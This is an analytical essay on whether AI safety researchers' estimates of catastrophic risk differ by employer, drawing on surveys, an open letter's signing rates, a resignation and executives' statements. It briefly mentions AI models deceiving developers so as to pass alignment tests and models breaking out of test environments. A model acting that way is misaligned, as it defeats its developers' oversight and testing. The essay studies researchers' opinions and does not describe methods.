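The direct evidence about safety researchers is anecdotal. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical history of the company, recounts that when its founders left OpenAI and said they wanted to put safety first, prominent people in the safety community recommended that engineers apply. If that is right, the company's stated priority affected recruitment before it had much of a record. But the author thinks the community was wrong to trust Anthropic and selects events that support that view. The founders were also well known in the field, and people may have joined because of them rather than because of what they said about safety.

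There is much better data on party politics. For *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* (2024), Sahil Chinoy and Martin Koenen matched voter records with online résumés to follow 34.5 million people. They found that a Democrat's or Republican's co-worker was 10% more likely than expected to belong to the same party. If the expected share were 50%, for example, the actual share would be 55%.

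Chinoy and Koenen then asked whether people adopt the politics of their workplace or choose workplaces that fit their politics. They compared workers' party registration before and after a job change. Workers without a party tended to move towards the politics of their new workplace, but registered Democrats and Republicans didn't, and the average effect was too small to explain the clustering. In survey experiments, they asked people to choose between similar jobs that differed in pay and political character. The median Democrat or Republican would give up about 3% of annual pay for the job that better fit their politics, and preferences that strong were enough to produce roughly the clustering observed.

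If safety researchers cared about congenial colleagues only as much as the median partisan does, they would give up 3% of their salary to work with them. Someone offered $550,000 a year by a company would give up to $16,500. That could decide between two frontier companies with similar pay, but hardly ever between that company and a nonprofit that paid $184,000, because choosing the nonprofit would mean giving up $366,000, or about two thirds of the salary. Most of the sorting by taste would therefore happen among the companies.

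There are several reasons to doubt this inference from political beliefs to beliefs about AI risk. Party politics has little to do with most people's jobs, while a view about AI risk may imply that the job itself is harmful. A person who thinks an employer might help to kill everyone would presumably give up more than 3% of their pay to avoid working there. Party loyalty is also fairly stable, whereas one alarming experiment can change a researcher's estimate of the risk. And some worried researchers look for employers they disagree with, hoping to make them more careful, while few Democrats join a conservative firm to change it.

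### How a vague position can attract opposites

A published position can also attract people who disagree with each other. Anthropic, for example, describes three scenarios without giving their probabilities. One applicant might give the optimistic scenario 60%, the intermediate one 35% and the pessimistic one 5%, while another gives them 5%, 35% and 60%. Both put 35% on the intermediate scenario, where Anthropic expects safety research to matter most, and both can sincerely tell an interviewer that they support the portfolio. But the first believes she is joining a company that will probably find alignment easy, while the second thinks he is there to gather evidence for a halt.

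Working together wouldn't necessarily bring their views closer. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model passing even very hard alignment tests might indicate either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic, since a deceptive model would pass too. Suppose a model is certain to pass in both of those scenarios and has a 50% chance of passing in the intermediate one. If it passes, both applicants become more confident and their views move further apart. The first applicant's probabilities become 73%, 21% and 6%, and the second's become 6%, 21% and 73%. (Each starting probability is multiplied by the chance of a pass in that scenario, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%.)

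In Schneider's terms, the vague statement made attraction a weaker filter and left more of the sorting to attrition. The two may discover their disagreement only when they have to decide whether to release the model. Until then, an outsider who inferred from the company's one published document on the difficulty that Anthropic's staff all held the same view of it would be wrong about at least one of the two.

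An optimist reading OpenAI's statement will likewise notice the claim that deployment helps safety, while a pessimist will notice the warning about alignment by default. OpenAI describes the release of ChatGPT as a Rorschach test for the field, because people judged it a setback or a chance to learn depending on whether they expected progress to be sudden or continuous.

### Four checks for an applicant

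Asking whether a rival would sign the same sentence helps separate an organization's claims from its marketing. Almost any company would agree that safety is central to its mission, but MIRI would never sign OpenAI's claim that deployment aids safety, so that claim is informative about OpenAI's view. Where a statement appears also matters. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment blog, restates the company's commitment to safety in a footnote and announces that its safety teams are hiring.

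Bluntness is not a reliable sign of candour either. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that MIRI and its more moderate critics both honestly believe what they say, and that each also thinks its own style is better public relations. Even specialists find it hard to separate an organization's views from its messaging. *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, written by a MIRI researcher, objects both to OpenAI's strategy and to how the company communicates it, and admits trouble separating the two objections.

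**Applicants should check the date and look for a later version.** The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, the fourth revision since version 3.0 came out in February. Applicants should also compare the old and new texts, because an announcement can leave out important changes. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 explains the move to nonbinding goals at length but never mentions the earlier pledge to pause.

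MIRI has changed even more. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. It turned to alignment around 2003 and adopted its present strategy in 2023. When an organization changes strategy, some of its earlier staff remain. After MIRI posted the 2024 update on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wondered whether employees recruited partly for their optimism about solving alignment could switch to policy and outreach. For a year or two after such a change, the published position may describe an organization's next hires better than its current staff.

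**Applicants can compare the published position with what current staff say under their own names.** Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to its 2024 update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation in the next one to three years. In another footnote, MIRI says that its people differ in how much hope they have for technical work. An applicant who had read only the book would probably expect more agreement.

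Staff can also explain what an official text was supposed to mean. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) in a personal capacity. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to think the policy was a binding promise. That is a fair defence of the company, and a good reason to read the exceptions in any policy before relying on it. It also matters whether the staff are current. Google DeepMind's paper has 30 authors, and at least two of them, Alex Turner and Vladimir Mikulik, no longer work there.

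Each plan depends on an assumption that could turn out to be false, and the published documents are vague about what would happen then. An applicant could ask an interviewer the questions below to find out what evidence would change the plan.

| Organization | What the plan depends on | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety research on frontier models reduces the risk by more than building the models adds to it | What result would convince you that you were in the pessimistic scenario, and who would decide? |
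| OpenAI | Lessons from released systems carry over to the next ones | What failure, found before release, would make you stop relying on deployment to learn? |
| Google DeepMind | General capabilities don't jump far ahead of inputs | How large a jump would your current safeguards survive, and what would you do after a larger one? |
| MIRI | Governments can stop the race sooner than researchers can solve alignment | What technical progress would persuade you to put research first again? |

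It helps to ask two people at the organization the same question separately. If one says a single clear case of a model deceiving its developers would be enough to stop training, and the other calls such cases routine engineering problems, the organization has no shared answer, whatever it has published.

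## Surveying safety researchers by employer

Finding out whether lower risk estimates cluster at companies requires asking many researchers the same question and recording where each of them works. Official documents are a poor guide to what staff believe, and an applicant who questions two employees learns about one organization at most. Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran such a survey in May 2021. It is small and now old, but no later survey of safety researchers appears to have published risk estimates by named employer.

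### The 2021 survey

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports on two questions sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied. Both asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, the first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The answers are not quite estimates of p(doom) because, as one respondent complained, a future could be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of its potential. The second question also leaves out harm from people who use an obedient AI as a weapon.

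Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. At OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that has since closed, he relied on a representative to pass the survey to everyone who researched long-term AI topics. The figure of 117 is therefore approximate. CHAI's representative gave a number from memory. FHI's representative shared the survey widely, including with perhaps five to eight people who didn't really qualify. OpenAI's representative posted it in an 85-person Slack channel, told people to reply only if they fitted the description, and guessed how many people fitted it.

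Respondents could leave their employer blank, and 17 of them did. Nobody named DeepMind, and Anthropic was only a few months old and not on the list, so OpenAI is the only frontier company with any identifiable respondents. Bensinger published the answers without names, and they give these figures:

| Employer named | Replies | Too little safety research: mean | AI not doing what was intended: mean | Same question: median | Same question: range |
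|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 70% | 66–98% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% | 43% | 6–50% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% | 15% | 10–56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 26% | 2–30% |
| None | 17 | 33% | 45% | 35% | 3–95% |
| Everyone | 44 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2–98% |

(The last two rows leave out one person who answered with ranges instead of single numbers.)

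On the question about intentions, the 21 people at MIRI, CHAI, Open Philanthropy and FHI averaged 42%, twice OpenAI's 21%. MIRI's five respondents account for more than half of that gap. The other three organizations averaged 30%, and their median of 25% was slightly lower than OpenAI's median.

The rest of the gap comes from the highest estimates. Nobody at OpenAI gave more than 30%, while eight of the 16 people at FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy did. If the answers were unrelated to employer, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the 30% cut-off was chosen after looking at the answers.

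The evidence that MIRI was different is much stronger. Its five respondents gave the five highest answers among the 27 people who named an employer, which would happen by chance about once in 80,000 times. In 2021, this one nonprofit clearly stood apart, while answers differed much less by employer across the rest of the field. This result doesn't measure how much of the total disagreement MIRI's difference accounts for.

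Bensinger also used the survey to check his 2017 forecast that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would see a more than 10% chance of a permanent and drastic loss caused by unsolved technical problems. Of the 19 relevant respondents, only 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on the question about too little research, including all five at MIRI but only six of the 14 elsewhere. Another five answered exactly 10%, so the forecast would have held if it had said "10% or more" (16 of 19, or 84%). Bensinger had worked out the forecast with a researcher from outside MIRI, which is some evidence that he had not simply mistaken his MIRI colleagues' opinion for the field's. He suspects that the field had changed since 2017.

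### Blank affiliations and ambiguous wording

The 17 people who named no employer averaged 45%, compared with 37% for those who named one. Four of the 17 answered 80% or more. The published answers don't rule out that all four worked at OpenAI, which would raise its average from 21% to 48%, higher than at any other named employer except MIRI. If they worked at MIRI instead, its average would rise only from 80% to 84%.

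The question's wording is almost as much of a problem. One FHI respondent answered 50% but added that the figure might be 15% on the most plausible narrow reading of the question. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% if taking the words literally. Substituting those two figures lowers FHI's average from 27% to 21.5%, within a point of OpenAI's, so how two people read one phrase can account for nearly all of the gap between the academic institute and the company.

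Many respondents also described their estimates as unstable. The one who gave ranges put the risk from AI not doing what was intended between 10% and 90%. A respondent at CHAI wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a different mood, could move the answers by tens of percentage points. When an organization has only two respondents, one person's mood can change how worried the organization appears.

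### A survey without the companies

When discussing his results, Bensinger mentioned a similar survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett. They invited 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. The invitations went to researchers at FHI, MIRI, CHAI, Open Philanthropy and eight other research and policy organizations, and to some independent researchers, but not to anyone at OpenAI or DeepMind.

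The 2020 survey, which covered only people outside the companies, produced lower estimates than Bensinger's. It should have produced higher ones if people outside the companies were generally more pessimistic. Respondents put the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 23% on average, with a median of 10%. That average is close to what OpenAI's six respondents gave nine months later. The lower estimates are more surprising because the 2020 definition also covered misuse and wars that AI made worse, while Bensinger's question about intentions covered only AI that didn't do what its deployers wanted.

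Some of the gap between the surveys comes from who answered. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. If MIRI's share in Bensinger's survey had also been one in 43, the average for people who named an employer would have been 29% instead of 37%, which is more than halfway to the 2020 survey's 23%. The 2020 invitations also went to more small organizations and to groups whose main subject wasn't advanced AI.

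The answer formats differed too. In 2020 respondents picked from a menu with 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have led them to think low answers were normal. Bensinger let people type any number. He thought the menu might matter, though he doubted that listing the low numbers first had much effect.

Bensinger's position could have pushed answers up, since he works at MIRI and had just been arguing in an online forum against low estimates of some AI risks. He warned that respondents who had followed that discussion might have anchored on it or wanted to give answers he would approve of. The change in phrasing may also have raised answers, because "existential catastrophe" sounds more extreme than a future worth much less than it could have been. Some respondents in 2020 may also have read it as extinction, despite the definition. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed,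 because they all changed together.

Even questions with nearly the same wording can produce very different averages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5% before the event started, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are probably already worried. The audience also answered more than two years later, gave ranges, and was asked a question with an extra word ("unimpeded"). A 34-point gap between two surveys can thus arise for reasons unrelated to employers, so comparing polls that organizations ran separately on their own staff would prove very little.

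### Companies, academia and civil society

Jonas Schuett, who helped run the 2020 survey, later led a survey on a different subject that did compare company staff with others. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts in April and May 2023 whether companies trying to build AGI should adopt each of 50 practices, such as independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. Fifty-one experts replied.

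On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), average agreement with the statements about safety practices for companies was 1.54 among company respondents, 1.36 among people in nonprofits and think tanks, and 1.16 among academics. Company staff agreed most, which suggests they aren't complacent. But Schuett and colleagues chose the invitees for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so the company respondents weren't typical employees. The researchers also drew some of the statements from what companies already did or planned to do, and people may approve of their own employer's practices. Nor does agreement measure p(doom), since someone who wanted all frontier development to stop might see little point in an audit.

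The statistics are also weaker than they look. The test for overall differences between sectors treated 2,285 individual ratings as independent, but they came from only 51 people, and someone who strongly agrees with one safety practice will probably agree with the next. A few enthusiasts at companies could therefore have produced the result. When Schuett and colleagues compared the sectors on one practice at a time, they found no significant differences.

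Interviews from August and September 2025 show a clearer divide, this time between companies and universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they invited. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

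Most of the current company researchers saw a fairly clear path to such systems. The academics were more divided, with several expecting major obstacles, and most of those who expressed little concern were academics. The company staff all said they regularly discussed the possibility at work, and one said leaders encouraged it. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, in which raising the subject could make a person look like a crackpot.

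In these interviews, people at companies were more likely to take an extreme scenario seriously. That doesn't directly contradict the common story, which is about company safety teams and independent nonprofits, because the interviews were with AI researchers in general. Two nonprofit employees can't represent the nonprofits. But the interviews suggest that "inside the companies" and "outside the companies" are poor categories for a survey, because combining sceptical academics with worried nonprofit staff could produce an outside average that describes neither group.

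Participants in Field and colleagues' study generally said that their colleagues shared their views. People at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, which would mean that researchers are sorted when they join, though by belief in powerful AI rather than by optimism about it. The sceptics had another explanation for the differences between employers, that companies exaggerate what their systems can do because they have to impress investors. These are impressions, and the participants were not chosen at random. The first author alone developed the categories for the analysis, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the transcripts for the charts that compare types of employer.

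### Large and recent surveys that don't name employers

Severin Field had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and compared their answers by profession. Safety researchers' agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. Industry staff therefore seem to be the least worried group.

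However, Field asked respondents to choose one description of their current work, so a safety researcher at OpenAI could have picked either "industry" or "safety". If most safety researchers at companies picked "safety", the industry column mostly leaves them out. The safety group was also tiny. All nine of its reported averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered those statements. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

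In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, which they report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Among other questions, they asked respondents to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 people who answered wrote about existential risk, and another 4.0% mentioned alignment or control. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%.

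Karanam, who coded most of these answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share worried about existential risk was consistent between academia and industry. This is weak evidence against broad optimism in industry. About 126 people gave this answer, and since 23% of all respondents worked in industry or government, only about 29 of the 126 would have come from there. "Industry" also included any firm that publishes AI research. The safety teams at frontier companies could have been unanimous either way without visibly changing the result.

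The question also measures priorities rather than probabilities. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still worry most about a harm that is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues did find a difference by sector on another question, where people in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, against 4% in universities and research organizations).

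The most recent estimates come from attendees of the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, many of whom lead organizations in the field. Before the summit, its organizers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation (how far answers typically lie from the average) of 24 percentage points. People working on AI safety have since argued over how much of the field the summit represented.

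The organizers published no breakdown by employer, so their results can't show whether attendees disagreed mainly within organizations or between them. The same 24 points could arise if each organization had its own firm consensus and those views differed, or if every organization contained the whole range. At least one attendee also put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment, so some of the spread again comes from how people read the question.

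### Designing a better survey

A useful survey would start with a list of everyone eligible at each organization, made before any invitations go out. Suppose a company has 30 safety researchers, 20 who put the risk at 5% and ten who put it at 50%, so the true average is 20%. Worried people may be more likely to answer. If 60% of them reply but only 20% of the others do, the survey gets six answers of 50% and four of 5%, and the company's average appears to be 32%. The organizers couldn't detect this 12-point error from the results alone, but with a staff list they could see who hadn't replied, pick some of those people at random, and try much harder to get their answers.

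The list also requires the organizers to decide who counts as a safety researcher. If a company's representative sends the survey only to the alignment team, while a nonprofit's representative sends it to the whole staff, a difference between job types will look like a difference between employers.

Organizers should publish response rates for each employer, since an overall rate can hide large gaps. About 17 of the people who received Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI. If the five who named MIRI, whose answers averaged 80%, were its only respondents, the average for all 17 could be anything from 24% (if the other 12 would all have answered 0%) to 94% (if they would all have answered 100%). Neither extreme is plausible for MIRI in 2021, but the range shows how much an 80% estimate for all 17 depends on assuming that the other 12 resembled the five. Response rates by employer would also have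 shown whether nobody at DeepMind replied or people there replied without naming it, which is unclear from the published results.

Everyone should answer the same question, with the same definition of catastrophe, the same time horizon and a blank box for the number. Otherwise, differences in interpretation can distort the results. If everyone at one organization takes "catastrophe" to mean extinction and everyone at another includes loss of control, the two organizations will seem to disagree even when their staff hold identical views. Colleagues who talk every day could easily come to share an interpretation. If each organization instead has a mix of both interpretations, colleagues will seem to disagree with each other, which may hide real clustering.

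The survey could keep that question fixed and add a separate one about alignment difficulty, which would identify researchers like Lena, whose p(doom) is high although she thinks alignment is solvable. The organizers could also ask a random tenth of respondents the main question again a month later. If their answers typically moved by 15 points, a 10-point gap between two small teams would be weak evidence that the teams' views differ.

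O'Donovan and colleagues criticize asking respondents for probabilities because it treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and because a single number conceals how uncertain and varied their views are. These are good reasons not to read the average as a forecast, but they matter less when the purpose is to compare opinions. Respondents could also give a range to show how unsure they are.

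Protecting anonymity is hardest in small teams. If only two people at an organization reply and the published average is 39%, the one who answered 15% can work out that the other answered 63%. A team leader who knows most of the team's opinions could similarly infer individual answers from five or six replies. People who foresee this may leave their employer blank or give a number they feel safer reporting. If company staff who think the risk is high do so, the results will show an optimistic company and a pessimistic group of people who named no employer, and readers may wrongly conclude that the company's staff are optimistic.

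Schuett and colleagues collected names and affiliations in a separate questionnaire from the one on opinions, and didn't release the demographic data or written comments. A survey about employers can only partly follow this model, because it has to link each answer to an employer. An outside statistician could hold the linked data, publish averages only for organizations with, say, ten or more replies, and combine the smaller ones by type. The statistician could still use every answer to calculate the share of variation in views that is between organizations, which doesn't reveal any single team's average.

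Respondents should also list their past employers and the dates they moved. Suppose a company has ten researchers who put the risk at 10% and ten who put it at 50%, and five of the more worried group leave for a nonprofit. The company's average falls from 30% to 23%, and the nonprofit gains five people at 50%. If the survey recorded only current jobs, its results would fit the common story, and readers would probably conclude that worried people never joined the company. Job histories would show that these five used to work there.

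Bensinger contacted people who had recently left OpenAI, but his form had a single space for affiliation, so they could have written their old employer, a new one or nothing. Field and colleagues separated former company researchers from current staff and found that the former researchers had more mixed views on the path to automated research. There were only four of them, too few to tell whether doubters had left, leaving had changed their minds, or the difference was chance.

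Finally, the survey would have to be much larger than Bensinger's, which had six replies from OpenAI, to detect a modest gap. If estimates vary as much within each group as they did at the summit, with a standard deviation of 24 points, researchers would need about 90 replies from company staff and 90 from nonprofit staff to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. For the same chance of detecting a 30-point difference, they would need only ten replies from each group. Both figures assume random samples and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

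For a small organization, getting nearly everyone to reply matters more than the number of replies. A nonprofit with 12 researchers cannot supply 90 answers, but if all 12 reply, the average of their answers is the average for the whole staff, with no sampling error. Twelve volunteers from a company team of 100 could be badly unrepresentative.

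## Comparing the frontier companies with one another

Nobody appears to have run that kind of survey at the frontier companies. Judging whether Anthropic's staff worry more than staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta therefore means relying on material produced for other purposes, most of it between July and September 2026. This material consists of an open letter with over a thousand signatures, public replies to a resignation, video testimonials and remarks by executives. Only the letter involves enough people for any calculation.

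### Signatures per employee

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The list of signatories that GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

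OpenAI has nearly twice as many employees as Anthropic, so these totals understate the gap between them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by the number of people LinkedIn listed there on the same day.

| Company | LinkedIn headcount | Signatures (Trask's count) | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
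| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

Trask's counts are slightly higher than akrolsmir's, perhaps because people kept signing during the day or because Trask, who searched the page for each company's name, also counted stray mentions. The difference barely changes the rates, which with akrolsmir's counts are 9.6% for Anthropic, 3.2% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google. An Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee and about five times as likely as a Google employee.

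The Google rate is the least reliable of the three. The headcount used for it seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. If half of the 199 worked outside DeepMind, DeepMind's rate would be about 1%. Trask gave no figure for Meta. Its 62 signatures would match Google's rate if the relevant workforce were about 3,200 people, but a workforce ten times that size would cut the rate to 0.2%. The relevant workforce isn't obvious, because Meta's signatories include a network engineer and a content producer as well as AI researchers.

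All of these rates describe whole workforces, including recruiters and salespeople, while the common story is about safety teams. A difference in the share of employees who work on safety could explain the entire gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose half of the safety staff and 2% of everyone else sign at each of two companies. One company has 5,500 employees, 800 of them in safety, and collects 494 signatures, a rate of 9.0%. The other has 10,500 employees, 250 of them in safety, and collects 330, a rate of 3.1%. The team sizes are invented, but they roughly reproduce the real rates even though people who do the same job are equally likely to sign at either company.

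The people who lead safety work at all four companies signed the letter: Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike at Anthropic; Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety; Anca Dragan, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment; and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. Comparing the teams below them would require a staff list for each team, because many signatories gave only their employer's name and no job title.

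### What a signature means

The letter comes closest to a risk estimate when it describes "a real risk" that AI progress will speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It doesn't mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet. In thezvi's view, the drafters were ambiguous on purpose so that more people could sign. Nate Soares of MIRI complained, in remarks thezvi quotes, that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking out of test environments or future machines replacing humanity. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign the letter as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%.

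Some signatories disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that trying to pace AI development could do more harm than good, and that he signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are most likely. But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity can survive only if it coordinates to slow the race. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they don't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

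Signing was also easier at some companies than at others. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed it. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their boss, which usually takes little courage.

The public comments under the letter are consistent with this. Of Meta's 62 signatories, 14 left a comment (23%), compared with 16 of Google's 191 (8%), 15 of OpenAI's 330 (5%) and 22 of Anthropic's 533 (4%). One explanation is that signing was routine at Anthropic, so many people without strong feelings signed, while at Meta only the most motivated did. The average Meta signatory could then be more worried than the average Anthropic signatory, even if Meta's staff as a whole are less worried than Anthropic's.

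The number of signatures from each company also depends on how the letter circulated. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two nonprofits that helped organize it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and thezvi infers from the signatories' names that the organizers concentrated on senior staff. The list doesn't show how many people at each company had a chance to sign before publication. If, for example, the organizers reached 3,000 people at Anthropic and 1,920 at OpenAI, then about 18% of the people they reached at each company signed.

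The signing rates are still weak evidence that Anthropic's workforce is more concerned than OpenAI's. If OpenAI's staff were more worried, it would be rather surprising for Anthropic's rate to be three times as high. But the rates can't be converted into a difference in p(doom), and they provide almost no information about the safety teams.

### Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who signed the letter as an Anthropic employee, resigned six weeks later and compared the company with OpenAI, where he had also worked. International Business Times quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they race to get there first.

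This agrees with the signing rates, and few other people have worked at both companies and compared them in public. But Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. According to TechSpot, he joined OpenAI in July 2023 and moved to Anthropic only in July 2026, so he was comparing three years at one with about two months at the other. In two months, a newcomer may hear a lot about a company's mission but little of what people say when they are tired of it. Coxon also worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, so the colleagues he knew best were probably not safety researchers.

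Coxon attributes this attitude to "many" at OpenAI, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) leaves out "many" and attributes it to OpenAI's staff in general. Coxon's wording allows for a large worried minority at OpenAI, which could include the entire safety team.

### Worried researchers at three companies

Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade in a public reply to Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was writing in a personal capacity and about AI developers in general, so it is unclear whether he meant only Anthropic.

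If Marks is right, public statements exaggerate how worried the average employee is, since reporters mostly quote senior people. At a company where ten senior staff put the risk at 25% and 90 others put it at 5%, the average is 7%, but reporters would mostly hear 25%. Coxon claims that senior people soften their wording for the press, which would make public statements understate their worry. The two errors could partly cancel out, though nobody knows how large either is.

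Senior staff could be more worried than junior staff for at least two reasons. They may see more of the unreleased models and the plans for using them, and become alarmed. Or the people who joined when the companies were small and obscure, and who now hold the senior posts, may have been more worried from the start. Comparing senior and junior employees who joined in the same year would help to separate influence from sorting.

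Later in September, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video testimonials from current and former company staff. Reuters saw them first and reported on them in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*, carried by The Standard. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who does alignment research at OpenAI, gave no number but said nobody knew whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone.

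Nanda and Hubinger may disagree more than their similar figures suggest, because Hubinger's has a ten-year limit and Nanda's, as reported, has none. If Nanda meant 10% over the next century, with the risk spread evenly, he would expect only about 1% in the next decade and would be far less worried about the near future than Hubinger. Both also gave only a minimum, so either of them might believe 12% or 60%. The two figures therefore can't be used to rank Anthropic's safety researchers against Google DeepMind's.

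The testimonials come from a project for people who want to warn the public, so they show that these companies employ such people but not how many. The same applies to the colleagues who backed Coxon. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* describes a wave of support for Coxon from employees at various AI companies, including several who had worked with him. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from strangers, because colleagues may have formed their views together.

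Some of the concern comes from outside the safety teams. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's posts, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. That a senior researcher started wondering about this only in September 2026 fits Coxon's description of OpenAI. It also suggests that views there were changing, so a comparison from July might be out of date by October.

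### The people who laughed

Other insiders found Coxon's warning absurd. The BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some answered with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, Mesazhi's Albanian account of the BBC's report, explains that they thought predictions of extinction often depend on very hypothetical scenarios and lack concrete evidence. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there considered his fear exaggerated, because he offered so few details. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

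These sceptics came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and the BBC mentioned none from Anthropic. That fits Coxon's contrast, but the BBC may not have reached Anthropic's sceptics, or they may have been reluctant to laugh at a warning that senior colleagues had just endorsed. Some of the people quoted had already left their companies, so their views are poor evidence of what current staff think. Fraser's job title doesn't suggest a role on a safety team.

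It is also hard to infer from a joke how likely the speaker thinks a catastrophe is. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and founded a safety research company this year, told the BBC that people joked partly because the warning was so old. He said employees of AI companies hadn't suddenly started thinking the previous week that AI would kill everyone. Someone who has believed in a 10% risk for years might well laugh when other people first hear about it.

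### What the leaders have said

Executives' estimates of the risk attract the most attention, and readers often take them as the company's view. The estimates differ in date and wording, and some give no number. *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*, a Bosnian survey of the industry's sceptics in Forbes BiH, describes executives who reject the risk outright.

| Leader | Statement | Date | Reported by |
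|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | 2025 | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | As high as 20% that AI destroys humanity | Not given | Ghaffary |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The risk of extinction should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war | 2023 | NDTV |
| Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | No chance that AI kills everyone in three years | September 2026 | Forbes BiH |

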